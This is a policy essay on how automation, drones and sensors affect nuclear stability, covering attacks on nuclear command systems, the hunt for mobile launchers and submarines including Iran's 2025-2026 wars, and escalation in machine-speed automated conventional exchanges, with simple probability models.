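Acton also argued that although Russia's warning system had enough backups to survive the loss of one radar, Russia had no reason to assume that Ukraine would stop there. He added that an "uneventful outcome should not obscure the potential dangers", because even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war is serious. This is a fair point, but it would justify almost any amount of caution unless someone can say how small the increase is, and neither side of the debate has a good estimate.

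Automation affects the sceptics' argument more than Acton's. Kroenig and Massa accept that an automated response or pre-delegated authority could make a launch possible within six minutes, but wrote that no nuclear state had such a plan at the time. Perimeter was at least a partial exception even then, and North Korea's 2022 law on automatic strikes may be another. The sceptics' list of alternatives, such as negotiating, also assumes that a person is there to choose one, but a system with a rule to launch when the command post falls silent would launch without that choice.

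### Separating the systems or leaving them alone

Governments could give nuclear forces their own satellites, radars and command posts. An enemy fighting a conventional war would then have little reason to attack them, and an attack on them would be easier to interpret. But the cost is a significant obstacle for Russia. China would lose the protection that uncertainty gives its conventional missiles, and would have to reorganise its missile force. For the United States, Acton finds drawbacks in both dedicated nuclear systems and large numbers of simpler shared ones, and concludes that the best design is unclear.

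Pakistan has recently tried to keep a conventional missile force separate from nuclear command. In August 2025, three months after the fighting with India, it announced an Army Rocket Force with only conventional missiles. The Diplomat (2025) reports that the force answers to army headquarters rather than the National Command Authority, and has its own headquarters elsewhere to avoid entanglement with nuclear command. *A rocket force*, in The News, reports that Pakistan had until then refrained from using its dual-purpose missiles in a conventional role.

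Pakistan's new missile force makes it easier for India to recognise a Pakistani missile as conventional. An article in South Asian Voices warns that it may also make a conventional war more likely, because both governments may feel safer starting one. It does not solve the problem at Nur Khan, where an air base stood close to the nuclear headquarters. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) reports that a constitutional amendment in November 2025 put the Strategic Plans Division under the new Chief of Defence Forces, who is also the army chief. The new missile force and the nuclear arsenal therefore have separate headquarters, but both ultimately report to him.

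Rivals could instead agree not to attack certain systems. Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021) argues that the United States, Russia and China share an interest in protecting the high-altitude satellites that provide warning and carry nuclear orders. Acton has suggested a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude and a norm against any cyber interference with command systems. The test ban would be easier to verify, because other countries can observe a test in space. The cyber norm would require governments to stop spying on networks they strongly want to watch, and it would be hard to confirm that they had stopped.

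Any such promise has a military drawback, because a protected satellite could go on helping an enemy intercept conventional missiles. Kroenig and Massa object that the United States would have to spare a large share of Russian and Chinese forces, because so many of them have both nuclear and conventional roles. The promise would also bind only those who made it, so an agreement between the United States and Russia would not have stopped Ukraine from attacking the radar at Armavir.

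India and Pakistan already have a limited agreement of this kind. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers sites that contain nuclear material, such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not command headquarters. The Strategic Plans Division headquarters would be easy to write into the agreement because its location is well known. But India would then have to decide how close to it a missile could land, and Pakistan might be tempted to move other headquarters next to it.

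A government can also reduce the danger without an agreement. Acton proposes making a senior Pentagon official responsible for considering escalation risks when the department buys weapons and plans wars. He also points out that NATO has a reason to strike command systems deep inside Russia because it has few troops in and near the Baltic states and would need time to reinforce them. A larger force there would reduce the need for those strikes. Russia would see the buildup as a provocation, but this would happen in peacetime, when there is more time to work out what it means.

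## Whether drones and sensors can find hidden nuclear forces

An enemy can take away a country's ability to retaliate by destroying its nuclear weapons, even if the country's radars and command posts are left alone. Strategists call this counterforce. Governments have guarded against it by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding them at sea or on trucks, and building more than an enemy could destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. They want the United States to improve its own counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal.

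The change is clearest for silos. Lieber and Press write in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The change is harder to quantify for hidden forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press accept that finding such missiles is still a major challenge, but point to better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and to computers that process the results much faster.

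Autonomy would mostly help with the search for hidden forces. Drones could watch a suspected hiding place for long periods, and software could combine their video with satellite images and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow a vehicle almost in real time, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes. At sea, sensors laid in advance in narrow waters could report each submarine that passed.

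### How many launchers an attacker can afford to miss

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers has a much lower chance of destroying them all. If the outcomes are independent, it is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. The chance falls quickly as the arsenal grows:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
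| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Lieber and Press write that plausible strikes could eliminate even 200 hardened silos. By their figure, each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, so one warhead for each silo would leave about twenty silos intact, and two would leave about two. An attacker would need three for each silo, or 600 in all, to have an 82 per cent chance of destroying every one. Greater accuracy has made such an attack conceivable, but the attack would still use a large part of any arsenal.

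Real outcomes would not be independent. A disguise that fools the attacker's software at one launcher may fool it at all of them, and a single stolen document could reveal every launcher's location. In the extreme case, where all ten launchers survive or are destroyed together, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none.

#### Whether one survivor is enough

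Horowitz and colleagues point out that a single missed weapon could destroy a city, so even a small chance of missing one may deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes this as the optimistic side of a long debate. The argument is convincing for a leader who is at peace and could leave the enemy alone, but less so for one who already expects the enemy to launch.

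Let *q* be the chance that an enemy with ten single-warhead missiles will fire them all if nobody attacks first. Waiting then means an average of 10*q* warheads landing, while striking first, with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, means an average of half a warhead. A leader who wants to minimise the number of warheads that land should therefore strike if *q* is above 5 per cent. A leader who cares only about whether any warhead lands should wait unless *q* is above 40 per cent, which is the chance that at least one launcher survives a first strike. One survivor is therefore a strong deterrent in ordinary times but a much weaker one in a severe crisis, particularly against a leader who thinks that losing one city is far better than losing ten.

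If missile defences stopped half of the surviving missiles, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether would rise from 60 to about 78 per cent. The surviving forces also need to receive an order to fire, which they might not if the attacker has disabled the command system.

### Hunting a mobile missile

To destroy a missile on a truck, an attacker has to find the truck, identify it, track it, pass its location to a weapon and strike before it moves away. If each of these five steps works 95 per cent of the time, the attacker has a 77 per cent chance of destroying one truck and an 8 per cent chance of destroying all of a group of ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each truck, the attacker needs every step to work about 99 per cent of the time.

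Finding the truck has become easier. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur over land about 30 per cent of the time, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellite cameras could have observed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be very expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion over twenty years. It could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

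The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 plan, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could observe the Earth's surface persistently. This is probably the largest change in favour of countries searching for hidden nuclear forces.

Identifying the truck is a separate problem. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile and launcher that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry. Even with the best satellite images, analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. If software examined 300,000 lorries and wrongly labelled only one in a thousand as a launcher, it would still report 300 launchers that did not exist.

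A mobile missile launcher rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that most countries keep the missile crew and the warhead crew apart for safety, and that these crews and their guards have to communicate. An enemy could listen to their radios or follow the convoy through hacked security cameras and number-plate readers. The missiles' owner could send out false signals in response. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. They add that a country may never practise with all its disguises in peacetime, so the enemy's software might have to recognise some of them for the first time in a war.

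#### The distance a truck can cover

During the thirty-minute flight of an intercontinental missile, a mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position. Assuming a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs somewhat more than (20/3)², or about 44, warheads to cover that circle, because the blasts have to overlap. If the launcher has to stay on one straight road, about seven are enough. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate several to a dozen warheads for a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose among roads or leave them.

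An attacker needs many more warheads if its information is old. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Lieber and Press assume that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft adding to the coverage. If the last sighting were 24 minutes old when the attacker fired, the truck could have gone 36 kilometres, and the attacker would need 144 warheads to destroy it.

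The attacker could instead update the missile's target in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive target updates, because it fears an enemy could interfere with the updates or even divert the warhead. A ballistic missile releases its warheads about ten minutes after launch, and current warheads cannot manoeuvre after that.

An armed drone already circling nearby would avoid most of these difficulties, since a truck can move only about a kilometre in two minutes. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggested on ChinaTalk that the United States could use loitering conventional weapons against mobile launchers and would then no longer need to reserve nuclear warheads for them. Autonomy could help more here than another thousand satellites. But the drones would have to be over enemy territory before the attack began. Air defences could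 shoot them down, and a government that noticed dozens of armed drones gathering above its missile bases would have clear warning of an attack.

### What happened to Iran's launchers

The American and Israeli campaigns against Iran are the best recent test of hunting missile launchers, though conditions were unusually favourable to the attackers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains that in June 2025 Iran's air defences were too weak to protect launchers as they left their underground bases. Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers and struck tunnel entrances, which trapped the remaining missiles inside.

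In the much longer war of 2026, Israeli officials said by mid-March that they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers. Another week of intensive strikes barely changed that figure, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported an American intelligence assessment that about half of the launchers were still intact, possibly including some that were buried but not destroyed. Israeli officials said 20 to 25 per cent were still in operation, and The Soufan Center (2026) attributes the gap to different criteria.

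In May, a month after the ceasefire, the estimates still differed. According to American intelligence assessments described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, called such reports inaccurate but gave no figure of his own. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) estimated that Iran had lost about half of its launchers.

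Iran's countermeasures caused part of the confusion. Iran used many decoys, and American officials did not know how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real, according to Ynet. Iranian crews also dug launchers out of bombed caves and bunkers and put them back into use. The Americans had sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying the sites because they wanted to save their limited stock of bunker-busting bombs for a possible war in Asia.

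Even the most favourable of these figures falls far short of what a disarming strike requires. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would have only about an 11 per cent chance of destroying all of ten. The forces hunting launchers in Iran also had nearly forty days and control of the air, while a disarming strike would have to finish before the other side could fire. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent. That is a major achievement in a conventional war, but the remaining attacks would be a disaster if the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

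The comparison with Iran has limits. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers could save ammunition and accept that some launchers would survive. A nuclear strike could destroy launchers over a much wider area, and nobody would have time to dig out the rest. But Russia and China have more territory and far better air defences than Iran.

*The Future of Intelligence Space Assets*, a recent Cipher Brief piece, is more confident about the sensors. It argues that combining radar and optical satellites threatens the survival of mobile missiles, because a disguise then has to fool both kinds of sensor at once. This is a good reason to expect crude camouflage to fail, though a launcher that closely resembles a lorry might still pass. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged that AI was unlikely to change the prospects for counterforce much. For mobile missiles, they now seem to have slightly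 underestimated how much easier launchers would be to find, but their judgment about destroying all of them still looks sound.

### Following a submarine

Missile submarines are hard to find, but Lieber and Press note that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. To do the same, cheap underwater drones would have to complete more steps than they would against a truck. They would have to detect an object, classify it as a missile submarine, localise it (work out its position precisely enough to attack) and hold contact until a weapon comes within range. This can take hours or days.

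Horowitz and colleagues describe three physical limits on drones. The first is power. An underwater drone has no air for burning fuel, so it relies on batteries or fuel cells and has to return to base often. Gliders that draw energy from temperature differences in the sea can stay out far longer, but they are too slow to follow a submarine.

Sensor range is the second problem. A small drone can carry only small sensors, and water is hard to sense through. If each drone could detect a submarine within 5 kilometres (again an assumed figure), it would cover about 79 square kilometres. Covering a million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 12,700 drones, plus replacements for those recharging. A submarine moving quietly at five knots would cross one drone's detection area in about an hour, so tracking it all day would require repeated handovers from one drone to another without losing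 contact.

The third limit is communication, which the handover depends on. Underwater signals travel only short distances and carry little data, so to communicate farther the drones need relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam. The hunters could lose the submarine during even a short interruption. In the open ocean, the nearest ship or aircraft with a suitable weapon would probably be far away, so the submarine's crew would have time to react. Armed drones would shorten the wait, but somebody would still have to coordinate them. To prevent retaliation, the hunters would also have to complete the whole sequence against every submarine at nearly the same time, because an attack on one would alert the others.

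Satellites offer little help in finding submarines. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if its operators already knew where to look. Fetter and Sankaran write that a submarine travelling at five knots and a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves.

#### Narrow waters

At a chokepoint, such as a strait, drones can watch a line instead of searching an area. With the same assumed range, about thirty drones could cover a 300-kilometre gap. Horowitz and colleagues found that only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through chokepoints to get within range of their main targets. Chinese submarines must pass the island chain off China's coast to threaten the whole United States, but China also has land-based missiles with enough range to do so. British submarines can go north or south of Ireland, and John Gower,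 a retired British admiral, has argued that watching both routes would still take a great many sensors.

The submarine's own navy would try to counter those sensors. It could jam or destroy them, or send out decoys that imitate a submarine. Drones in a known strait are also easier to find than those spread over an ocean. A crew that suspected a trap could change course.

#### Whether AI could make the ocean transparent

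The estimate of 12,700 drones depends on the detection range. Doubling the range cuts the number to a quarter, and a tenfold increase cuts it to about 130. AI might matter most in software that picks out fainter signals from the noise, which increases the range without any change to the sensor. The US Navy's research office has worked on such software through Task Force Ocean, a programme to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can.

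Specialists disagree about how far this will go. Vaddi said on ChinaTalk in 2026 that transparent oceans were not close, though he thought even a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, replied that governments could not count on hiding such huge vessels even for the next five to ten years. Neither gave a measurement to support his view, and navies closely guard the figures that would settle the matter. McGuire still would not cancel America's new missile submarines, which suggests he sees the danger as something to plan for rather than an established fact.

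The 2019 assessment therefore holds up better at sea than on land. Cheaper satellites have improved the search for trucks, but they do not remove the limits on power and communication under water.

### When governments misjudge the danger

A state searching for hidden launchers may overestimate its ability to find them. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise a missile from images taken at an angle. Given images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. A leader who took 90 per cent as the chance of identifying each of ten launchers would put the chance of identifying all ten at about one in three. With the true rate of 25 per cent, it would be about one in a million.

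The government that is hiding its weapons may make the opposite mistake. It cannot easily find out whether an enemy can follow its submarines, because an enemy who could would keep it secret. It also has reason to assume the worst, since it could lose its whole arsenal if it is wrongly confident. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) says that Soviet planners assumed Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for missile interceptors in orbit, would work, and expanded their own programmes for missile interceptors and anti-satellite weapons in response. The paper traces Russia's present investment in nuclear-armed satellites to that reaction.

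Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government may raise its alert level or delegate launch authority if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that automation threatens its deterrent. Reassuring such a government would be difficult. Vaddi pointed out that in peacetime the United States wants other countries to feel secure about their second strike, but it would want to be able to find their weapons if a nuclear war began. It is therefore unlikely to promise not to develop sensors that could find them.

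A higher alert level can also make the weapons easier to find, because launchers that leave their garrisons bring guards, crews and radio traffic with them. Radio silence would hide them better, but crews that seldom communicate with headquarters may miss an order to fire, so a frightened government could give them the order in advance.

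## When conventional war moves faster than people can decide

A government may also feel pressure to use nuclear weapons if it is losing a conventional war. If drones and software make that war much faster, the government's leaders may fear defeat before they understand what is happening. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, spoke of armed conflict at "machine speed", with computers acting too quickly for people to review each step. According to Horowitz and colleagues, some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", the point at which fighting outpaces human decisions altogether.

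Conventional war can speed up in three ways, each with different consequences. A single engagement becomes faster when a computer aims and fires a ship's guns sooner than a sailor could. A campaign becomes faster when software finds targets and drafts plans in hours instead of days, though people still give the orders. In an automated exchange, two opposing systems respond to each other without anyone approving the steps in between.

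In an interview with War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war in Iran. Faster planning did not bring a sudden collapse, even though Iran had weak air defences. The war lasted nearly forty days, and Iran kept a large part of its missile force. Planning software also cannot start an automated exchange by itself, because its output goes to people.

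### Thirty moves before anyone intervenes

If two automated systems respond to each other every ten seconds, and an officer needs five minutes to understand the situation and order a halt, the systems will make thirty moves before the order takes effect.

How much harm those thirty moves do depends on the rules behind them. Suppose the first move has a size of 1, measured in missiles fired or computers disabled, and each side's rules make its reply somewhat larger or smaller than the move it answers:

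| Rule for replies | Size of the thirtieth reply |
|---|---|
| Both sides reply 10% less strongly | 0.04 |
| Both sides reply in kind | 1 |
| Both sides reply 10% more strongly | 17 |
| One side replies 50% more strongly, the other 20% less | 15 |

The escalation in the last two rows comes from the rules, not from their speed. At one move a day, the same rules would produce the same result if nobody intervened, but the exchange would take a month and somebody would stop it. The last row is the most worrying because the exchange still grows fifteenfold even though one side has programmed restraint. Neither side could discover this beforehand, since each keeps its rules secret and can test them only against a guess at the other's.

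Missile flight times and stocks limit such an exchange. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second needs more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a ship carries only so many. Replies every ten seconds are more realistic for jamming, cyber attacks and drones that are already close together. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, argues that defenders in cyber and electronic warfare must let machines respond because the attacks also come at machine speed. These automated exchanges could also reach networks that serve nuclear command.

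In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird points out that a government might reduce its attacks to signal restraint or make room for talks. A weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could respond to the lull by attacking. It could also mistake a show of resolve for preparation to strike.

### Automated defences as a working example

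Armed forces have let machines fire on their own for decades to stop incoming weapons. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes how an active protection system on an armoured vehicle can detect a rocket-propelled grenade, track it and launch a countermeasure before the crew notices anything. The crew could not react in time, because a grenade averaging 300 metres a second crosses 150 metres in half a second. American warships with the Aegis combat system have a mode called Auto-Special, which shoots down incoming warheads according to preprogrammed rules.

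In a pre-authorised response, people write the rules in advance. On a warship, for example, a rule might be to engage any object that is heading for the ship above a certain speed, has come within a certain distance and does not identify itself as friendly. A commander decides when to switch on the automatic mode. The computer then compares each radar contact with the rules, assigns an interceptor to any that match and fires. A person supervising the system, or "on the loop", can stop it if there is time.

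The arrangement is tolerable because the condition is fairly easy to observe and the response is small. A mistaken launch usually wastes an interceptor, although the Patriot accidents of 2003 show that it can kill friendly pilots. Judging whether a nuclear attack has begun, however, can take a great deal of interpretation, and any mistaken nuclear launch would have grave consequences.

Automated defence can still cause escalation. An automated system may shoot down an airliner or a crewed military aircraft that was only passing by. An opponent who notices that a fleet has switched to automatic may wonder whether it expects an attack or is about to start one. Good defences also encourage larger attacks. If a ship can stop twenty missiles at once, an opponent who wants to hit it has to start with thirty instead of firing five and seeing what happens. A cyber defence may even strike back at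 the computer from which an attack seems to come, without anyone having checked the target.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers defensive systems less worrying than offensive ones, particularly if people can intervene. But militaries have a reason to extend this kind of autonomy to other weapons. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compared remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in a tabletop battle and found the remotely operated ones easier to exploit. An enemy can jam the radio link between a vehicle and its distant operator, while a fully autonomous vehicle does not depend on that link.

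### Flash wars and the flash crash

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the claim that automated forces could accidentally start a large war within minutes. Such a war is called a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

That afternoon a large investor's computer program began selling stock index futures with no price limit. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, passing about 27,000 back and forth in fourteen seconds while the price kept falling. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point and recovered most of the loss before the market closed. As in the last row of the table, the damage came from the way the programs interacted, although each had more or less done what its designers intended.

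The crash ended quickly partly because the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators added automatic pauses for individual shares. A flash war between two navies would be worse in these respects, because no authority above them could stop both at once and nobody could undo the sinking of a ship.

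The comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger in other respects. A trade costs almost nothing and a computer can repeat it thousands of times, whereas every missile has to be loaded, fired and replaced. The trading programs also had permission to trade from the start. A ship's defensive computer has no authority over the air force, so an exchange could spread from one kind of weapon to another only if commanders had authorised each step beforehand or chose to take it themselves. A flash skirmish therefore seems plausible with existing technology, but a flash war would need a long chain of permissions, and a nuclear one would also need either an automated launch system or a person frightened enough to order a launch.

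A government could build pauses into its automated systems, similar to trading halts on a stock exchange. For example, it might limit a system to five attacks before an officer has to renew its permission, but let it keep intercepting incoming attacks. If each reply were 10 per cent larger than the one before, stopping after ten moves instead of thirty would hold the last one to 2.6 times the size of the first. However, the other side's machines might keep attacking during the pause.

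Experts who played a war game organised by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution still favoured a milder form of one-sided restraint. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refuses or cheats (Breaking Defense, 2024). Existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air fit such vehicles badly or not at all. Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which governments would share information about these systems. Both ideas could prevent some exchanges from starting, but neither would interrupt one already under way.

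Drones may also make escalation less likely, because losing one is easier to accept than losing a crew. In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, broke its propeller and forced it to crash. Panter argues in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* that the Russians probably understood that military retaliation was unlikely, since "wrecking a drone is not like killing people". He contrasts this with a incident in late 2022 in which Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British surveillance plane. Senior defence officials thought that incident could have had severe consequences. If an automated exchange at first destroyed only machines, leaders might have a chance to stop it before anyone died.

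### RAND's war game with autonomous forces

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND explored some of these possibilities in a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players acted for China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asia where every side had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many decisions to machines, but many of its forces still had crews. The Americans and Japanese had people make the decisions and put more uncrewed vehicles at risk.

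According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyber attack that cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from the central AI system advising China's commanders, but the carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much. China only watched as American and Japanese ships then held a large exercise, with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

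Next, China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the blockade, which failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first loss of life in the game. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets around the islands, causing some casualties, and declared victory when the fleets withdrew out of range. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

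RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Crewed forces, it found, might deter better than uncrewed ones. Players had signaled resolve by switching systems to more autonomous modes.

The sequence of moves supports the point about signals better than the one about speed. The Americans had time to be puzzled by the one-ship blockade, and China had time to change its strategy after the blockade failed. The turning point was the sinking of the submarine, which happened because the American and Japanese players decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, which suggests a limit to Panter's argument. The loss of drones may be easy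 to forgive once, but an opponent who expects forgiveness may keep destroying them until someone responds with an attack on people.

The game also showed why the safer arrangement may not last. RAND considered escalation less likely, and mistakes less damaging, when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. The United States and Japan fought roughly this way, but they spent much of the game reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated. A navy that considered only military advantage would respond by handing more decisions to its machines.

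All of this comes from an exploratory game. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) distinguish exploratory games, which help people think about a new problem, from games that researchers design to run many times so they can draw inferences from the results. The submarine might have survived with other players or a different opening move.

The goals that players are given at the start of a wargame may greatly affect whether they escalate. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes games in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis and avoided war, even after the organisers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times, so this is a hypothesis rather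 than a finding. But RAND's game also began with a China determined to get its way, so some of the escalation may have come from that goal rather than from the machines.

CSIS ran a more controlled test in early 2023. Its crisis simulations randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, with no observable effect on their strategy. Players tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools whatever the rival's level of AI. This result counts against the idea that people panic merely because an opponent has advanced AI. It is much less informative about automated exchanges, because knowing that a rival has fast machines is different from being attacked by them.

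### The premium on haste

RAND's game ended before anyone considered nuclear weapons, so any account of how such a conflict could turn nuclear rests on argument. In Laird's account of how this might begin, a state facing weapons that act at machine speed has reason to fear a sudden and perhaps decisive attack. In a crisis, this fear creates pressure to strike first. In a war, the fear of "losing at machine speeds" could lead the state to escalate, possibly to nuclear use, while its leaders have less and less time to communicate or look for a way out.

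A frightened government might raise its alert level or delegate launch authority. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that it might also automate more of the launch process or adopt a policy of pre-emption. Each measure could seem sensible because it protects the government against a fast defeat, but an opponent who notices it may conclude that an attack is coming. Horowitz also argues that speed makes leaders rely more on intuition, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgments (System 1) and slower deliberation (System 2).

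Thomas Schelling's term for the advantage of acting first in such a situation was the "premium on haste". A simple model shows how it works. Let *b* be what a country would lose if its enemy struck first, and *a* the smaller amount it would lose if it struck first itself. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will strike, and assume for now that the country loses nothing if no attack comes. Striking costs *a* for certain, while waiting costs *pb* on average. The country does better by striking when *pb* is greater than *a*, that is, when

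*p* > *a*/*b*

Suppose *b* is 100. If *a* is 80, the country should strike only if it puts the chance of attack above 80 per cent. If a faster first strike would destroy more of the enemy's forces and so lower *a* to 60, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. The same calculation gives the 5 per cent threshold in the earlier example of an enemy with ten missiles, where *a* is half a warhead and *b* is ten.

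A secure second strike removes most of the premium. If the enemy can retaliate with devastating force whatever happens, striking first saves very little, so *a* is nearly as large as *b*. If *a* is 99, the country would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of an attack to justify striking first. As *a* approaches *b*, the threshold approaches 1, and no realistic warning could meet it.

The danger is greatest when each side's fear feeds the other's. Suppose two equal rivals both put their forces on alert, and each then raises its estimate of the chance that the other will attack from 30 to 65 per cent. Both still wait if *a* is 80, but if faster weapons have reduced it to 60, the alerts give both a reason to strike, although neither wanted a war.

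Real leaders are more cautious than the leaders in this model. The political scientist Dan Reiter (1995), cited by Horowitz and colleagues, argued that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. One reason may be that waiting leaves a chance of avoiding war, and leaders seldom feel sure enough that war is coming to give up that chance. The model is more useful for showing which way faster weapons shift leaders' incentives than for predicting when anyone would act.

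#### When speed gives leaders more time

Speed can also reduce the danger. Horowitz and colleagues note that modern sensors produce more data than people can examine, and that the US Defense Department's first use of what it called AI, Project Maven, helped analysts monitor drone video. Software that sorts such data quickly could show a worried leader that no surprise attack is under way. Rivals who know they can see each other this clearly also have less reason to attempt a surprise attack.

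In the model, better information keeps *p* from rising because of false fears. It can also reduce *b*, because a country that detects an attack sooner can disperse its aircraft and protect its commanders. If *b* falls from 100 to 85 while *a* stays at 80, the threshold rises from 80 to 94 per cent.

Whether automation gives leaders more time depends on what the opponent does. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation may help when one side uses it to react faster but do harm when both sides do. If software saves three minutes of analysis but the enemy's new weapons arrive five minutes sooner, leaders have two minutes less to decide. Governments can keep more of the benefit if they use AI mainly to understand what is happening and less to speed up their own attacks, though an opponent cannot easily check how they are using it.

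### When a country is losing

The model so far assumes that waiting costs nothing unless the enemy strikes. A country that is losing a conventional war pays a price for waiting anyway. If *c* is the cost of that defeat, waiting costs *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and the country does better by striking first when

*p* > (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*)

The numbers are again invented, with *b* at 100 throughout:

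| Situation | *a* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not losing | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Losing badly | 80 | 60 | 50% |
| Losing badly, but the enemy has a secure second strike | 99 | 60 | 97.5% |
| Defeat is as bad as striking first | 80 | 80 | 0% |

A secure second strike still strongly deters an all-out attack, even by a country that is losing badly, but it deters a limited one less well. A leader might use a single nuclear weapon, hoping to frighten the enemy into stopping. If he put the average harm from this gamble at 50 and the harm from certain defeat at 60, he would have a reason to try it even if he was sure that the enemy would never strike first with nuclear weapons.

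Governments have often looked to nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness. Eisenhower relied on them to offset the larger armies of the Warsaw Pact. Russia is now the weaker side, and Horowitz and colleagues write that both Russia and Pakistan have indicated they might use limited nuclear strikes to end a losing war on favourable terms. They also cite a 2009 article by two Russian strategists, who thought robots might eventually be as effective in battle as nuclear weapons. A government that believes this may see a large drone attack as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

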